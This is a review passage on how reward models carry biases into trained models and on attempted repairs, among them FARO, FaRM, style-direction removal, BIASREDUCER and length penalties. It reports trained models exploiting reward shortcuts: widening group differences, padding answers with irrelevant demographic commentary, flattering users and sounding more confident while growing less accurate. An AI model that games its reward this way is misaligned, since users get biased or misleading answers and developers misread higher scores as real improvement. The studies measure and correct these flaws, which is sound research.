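If a developer trains a language model to raise a preference score, a higher score afterwards mainly shows that the training worked as designed. A model trained with the scorer above could raise its score just by writing "he" more often, and the developer would record this as better writing. Testing on new prompts wouldn't help, because the scorer would favor "he" there too. A second reward model would help only if it didn't have the same bias, and many reward models share training data or an underlying language model.

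An experiment by Demir and colleagues shows why an independent measure matters. They first trained a four-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. They then trained it to score higher on a Skywork reward model, using pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and called for the same answer.

The model's preference scores rose, including on new prompts. But in ratings by three language-model judges not used in training, its answers to the two prompts in a pair became less alike on all four points checked: the advice, how capable the person was assumed to be, the tone, and whether there were needless comments on race or gender. The model also treated groups less equally in a test of yes-or-no decisions about people.

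The likely cause is the bonus, described earlier, that this family of reward models gives to answers tailored to the group in the prompt. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus for male prompts cancels out. Higher scores for certain answers to male prompts still affect training, and the language model can learn to give those answers.

This is the most direct evidence that a reward model can widen group differences in text, but it comes from one small language model and one reward model, and covers two genders and two races. The researchers also describe the starting model as unhelpful. Its answers may have initially differed little between groups partly because they were too generic, much as a damaged model can look unbiased.

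The evidence that the reward was at least partly responsible is stronger, because changing the reward slowed the growth in bias. In the most successful version, the researchers swapped the gendered or racial words so that both answers concerned the same person, scored both under the same prompt, and penalised a difference in average score. The judges rated this version highest, and it raised preference scores about as much as ordinary training did. But every version left the model more biased than it had been at the start.

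Shinoda and colleagues give example answers from two language models before and after training on a reward model's choices. After training, the answers were longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks. After training with a corrected reward model, one language model's answer went from five paragraphs to six, and the other's had the same number of paragraphs as before. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the effect is.

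### Stronger effects in images

The effects on images are much easier to see. Abdel Magid and colleagues kept an image generator fixed and repeatedly adjusted the random noise it starts from to raise a reward model's score. For the race test, they used prompts that did not mention race or gender, such as "A photo of a doctor", and chose starting noise that produced a person of a particular group.

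When the researchers altered images to raise their scores from the reward model HPS, 89% of the images that began with a non-white person ended with one who appeared white, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. When they lowered the scores instead, non-white people mostly kept their apparent race, which suggests that the effect depends on whether the score is raised or lowered. In a separate test, raising PickScore scores increased the share of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men.

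One weakness is that the researchers used a version of CLIP to identify race, and CLIP was also one of the reward models tested and the basis for HPS. Part of the measured shift could therefore reflect changes that CLIP associates with race but a person would not. Human labels for a sample would show how much of the shift this explains.

The same audit also found score gaps between images that were meant to differ only in the person's race or gender. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) disputes this kind of comparison, because separately generated images also differ in lighting, composition and rendering errors. In its tests, gradually altering a single image lowered the score whichever direction the change went. A scorer that penalises edits could therefore appear biased against whichever group the editing produced. That objection applies to the score gaps, but it doesn't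 explain why raising the score changed people's apparent race.

Neither result carries over directly to news text. A reward model can shape an image far more through adjustments to the noise than it can shape an article through a choice among 16 finished drafts.

### Building fairness into the reward model

Choi and colleagues add fairness constraints when they train the reward model, a method they call FARO. The quantity that training tries to minimise is

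$$\text{loss} = \text{error in predicting people's choices} + \sum_i \lambda_i \times \text{violation}_i$$

Each constraint limits how much one group's average predicted probability of the preferred response can differ from a reference group's, and a violation is the amount by which the difference exceeds that limit. Training raises the weight λ on any constraint that the model keeps breaking. Another version compares groups separately for the pairs the model ranks correctly and the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

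The reward models were trained on PRISM and tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Some questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". On these, the version based on demographic parity reduced the bias score, where zero means no bias, from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B and from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini. Accuracy on the same questions fell by less than a point for Gemma-2-2B and rose by about four points for Phi-3-Mini.

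BBQ is a good independent test because its questions were not used in the constraint. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint, so training on PRISM alone could have produced some of the improvement.

In a second test, the reward model ranked ten responses to each prompt about a range of social groups, and a separate classifier scored the toxicity of the top-ranked response. For Gemma, the best version of FARO cut toxicity to 19% of its level without ranking, compared with 71% for the baseline. For the other two models, every version stayed above 90%. The classifier comes from Detoxify's developers, so some of the reduction could be due to responses mentioning identity words less often.

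Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that a language model trained with a FARO reward will be at least as fair as one trained without it, apart from a small error. These two tests don't check that claim, because they use the reward model only to choose among answers.

FaRM, the repair that Li and colleagues propose, has a more serious problem with its measure of success. It takes answers written from the standpoints of two groups, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, and minimises

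$$\text{loss} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{average of } \big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The last term penalises moving the model's parameters θ away from their original values θ<sub>0</sub>. One of the two reported measures of fairness is the average squared difference in the first term. It fell by more than 80% for both reward models, but this is to be expected because training minimises that difference. With λ set to zero, a model that gave every answer the same score would do perfectly.

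The other measure, the gap between groups in how often the model agrees with people's own ratings, is more independent. It fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for the smaller model, much as it did for the larger one. But Li and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Some of the fall may also reflect worse rankings, as with the larger model.

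### Removing style from the score

Fein and colleagues correct a trained reward model without retraining it. They find the direction in the model's internal representation that separates padded answers from concise ones and remove it, much as SentenceDebias does for gender. Corrections for hedging and for an answer's position in a list work the same way.

On RewardBench 2, which was not used to build the corrections, average accuracy stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% after the length correction. In best-of-64 selection on new mathematics problems, the length correction brought the correlation between length and score close to zero, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

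The method failed for agreement with the user. Removing that direction made the models less likely to endorse a user's wrong answers, but it also did harm, such as making them less likely to endorse right ones. The model's internal signal for agreement seems to overlap with signals it needs.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adapts its corrections to each new set of texts. The method first identifies which internal patterns track features such as length, confidence and flattery, and prepares an edit for each feature to the final layer that produces the score. Given new texts, it finds the features that most affect the scores and applies the edits for those features, without information about which responses people preferred.

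Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest gain was on pairs chosen so that style pointed to the wrong response, where accuracy rose from 33% to 51%, about the same as random guessing.

Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with an original and an edited reward model, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. This is a better check than the benchmarks because it evaluates the text that training produced and uses a judge that wasn't involved in editing the reward model.

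| Language model | Reward model | Quality (1 to 10) | Unnecessary length | Flattery | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
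| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward model produced shorter, less flattering answers of equal or better quality. Neither study measured score gaps between social groups. Removing a length effect should shrink a gap caused by length, but it would not remove a gap caused directly by the words "she" or "he".

### Scoring the fairness of reasoning

Another option is a separate reward model for fairness. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, built one for decisions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. A language model reasons through each case 32 times. The fairness model scores every step of the reasoning, and the final decision is a vote that gives more weight to reasoning that scores as fairer.

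To train it, they had GPT-4o-mini label 255,000 steps of reasoning about BBQ questions as biased or unbiased. Its labels matched those of three of the researchers 75% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 88% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini labeled 79% of the steps unbiased. If the researchers did so as often, chance agreement would be about 67%, and kappa would be only about 0.25 between the model and the researchers and 0.64 among the researchers.

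Hall and colleagues' test of success is much better than their labels because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. They used recorded outcomes from three real datasets to compare error rates between groups. The gap between Black and white defendants in false predictions of reoffending fell by 25% to 75% without a loss of accuracy. Gaps also narrowed in judging whether online comments were toxic and in identifying people's occupations from biographies.

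The fairness model still makes some of the errors one would expect from its labels, in which GPT-4o-mini sometimes marked a step as biased just because it mentioned a group. In one example, a line of reasoning cited a racial statistic but based its decision on the defendant's record, while another used race in its conclusion. The two got almost identical fairness scores, 0.744 and 0.745. A scorer like this could penalise a news article for reporting on discrimination.

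### When one shortcut replaces another

Correcting one shortcut can push a language model toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model of three billion parameters with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{new score} = \text{preference score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

As λ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

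One plausible explanation is that hedging takes extra words and reward models already score it lower, so a length penalty further favors answers without it. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both the greater confidence and the lower accuracy. It doesn't show that one led to the other, because shorter answers may also leave less room to work out the facts.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can reliably detect this problem, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every text. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, repair and test results but start from different language models. After training, the repair succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, moves the bias to another feature in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The outcome depends on which texts the language model moves toward,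 and the fixed set doesn't contain that information.

Their retest of an earlier length correction shows how this can happen. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter responses higher. For three of them, this new length effect was larger than the original one.

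They also reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none was reported with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. For twelve of them, researchers had measured a real improvement in the resulting text but hadn't checked enough other features. The standard is demanding, and a repair that doesn't meet it may still have worked.

Something similar happened with race and gender in Demir and colleagues' experiment. One of their weaker repairs averaged each answer's scores under the two prompts, so that an answer favoured under only one would lose its advantage. The language model then produced fewer stereotypes and differences in tone, but it began adding whole paragraphs of irrelevant commentary about demographics. The researchers suspect this commentary scored well under both prompts.

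A publisher that corrects a scorer's preference for "he" should select articles or train a model once with the old scorer and once with the corrected one, then have people compare the resulting articles. Counting pronouns would only show whether the correction had its intended effect, so the readers should also check accuracy, length, confidence, and details such as children or appearance, using articles from at least two language models. The comparison can rule out new biases only in the features they check.
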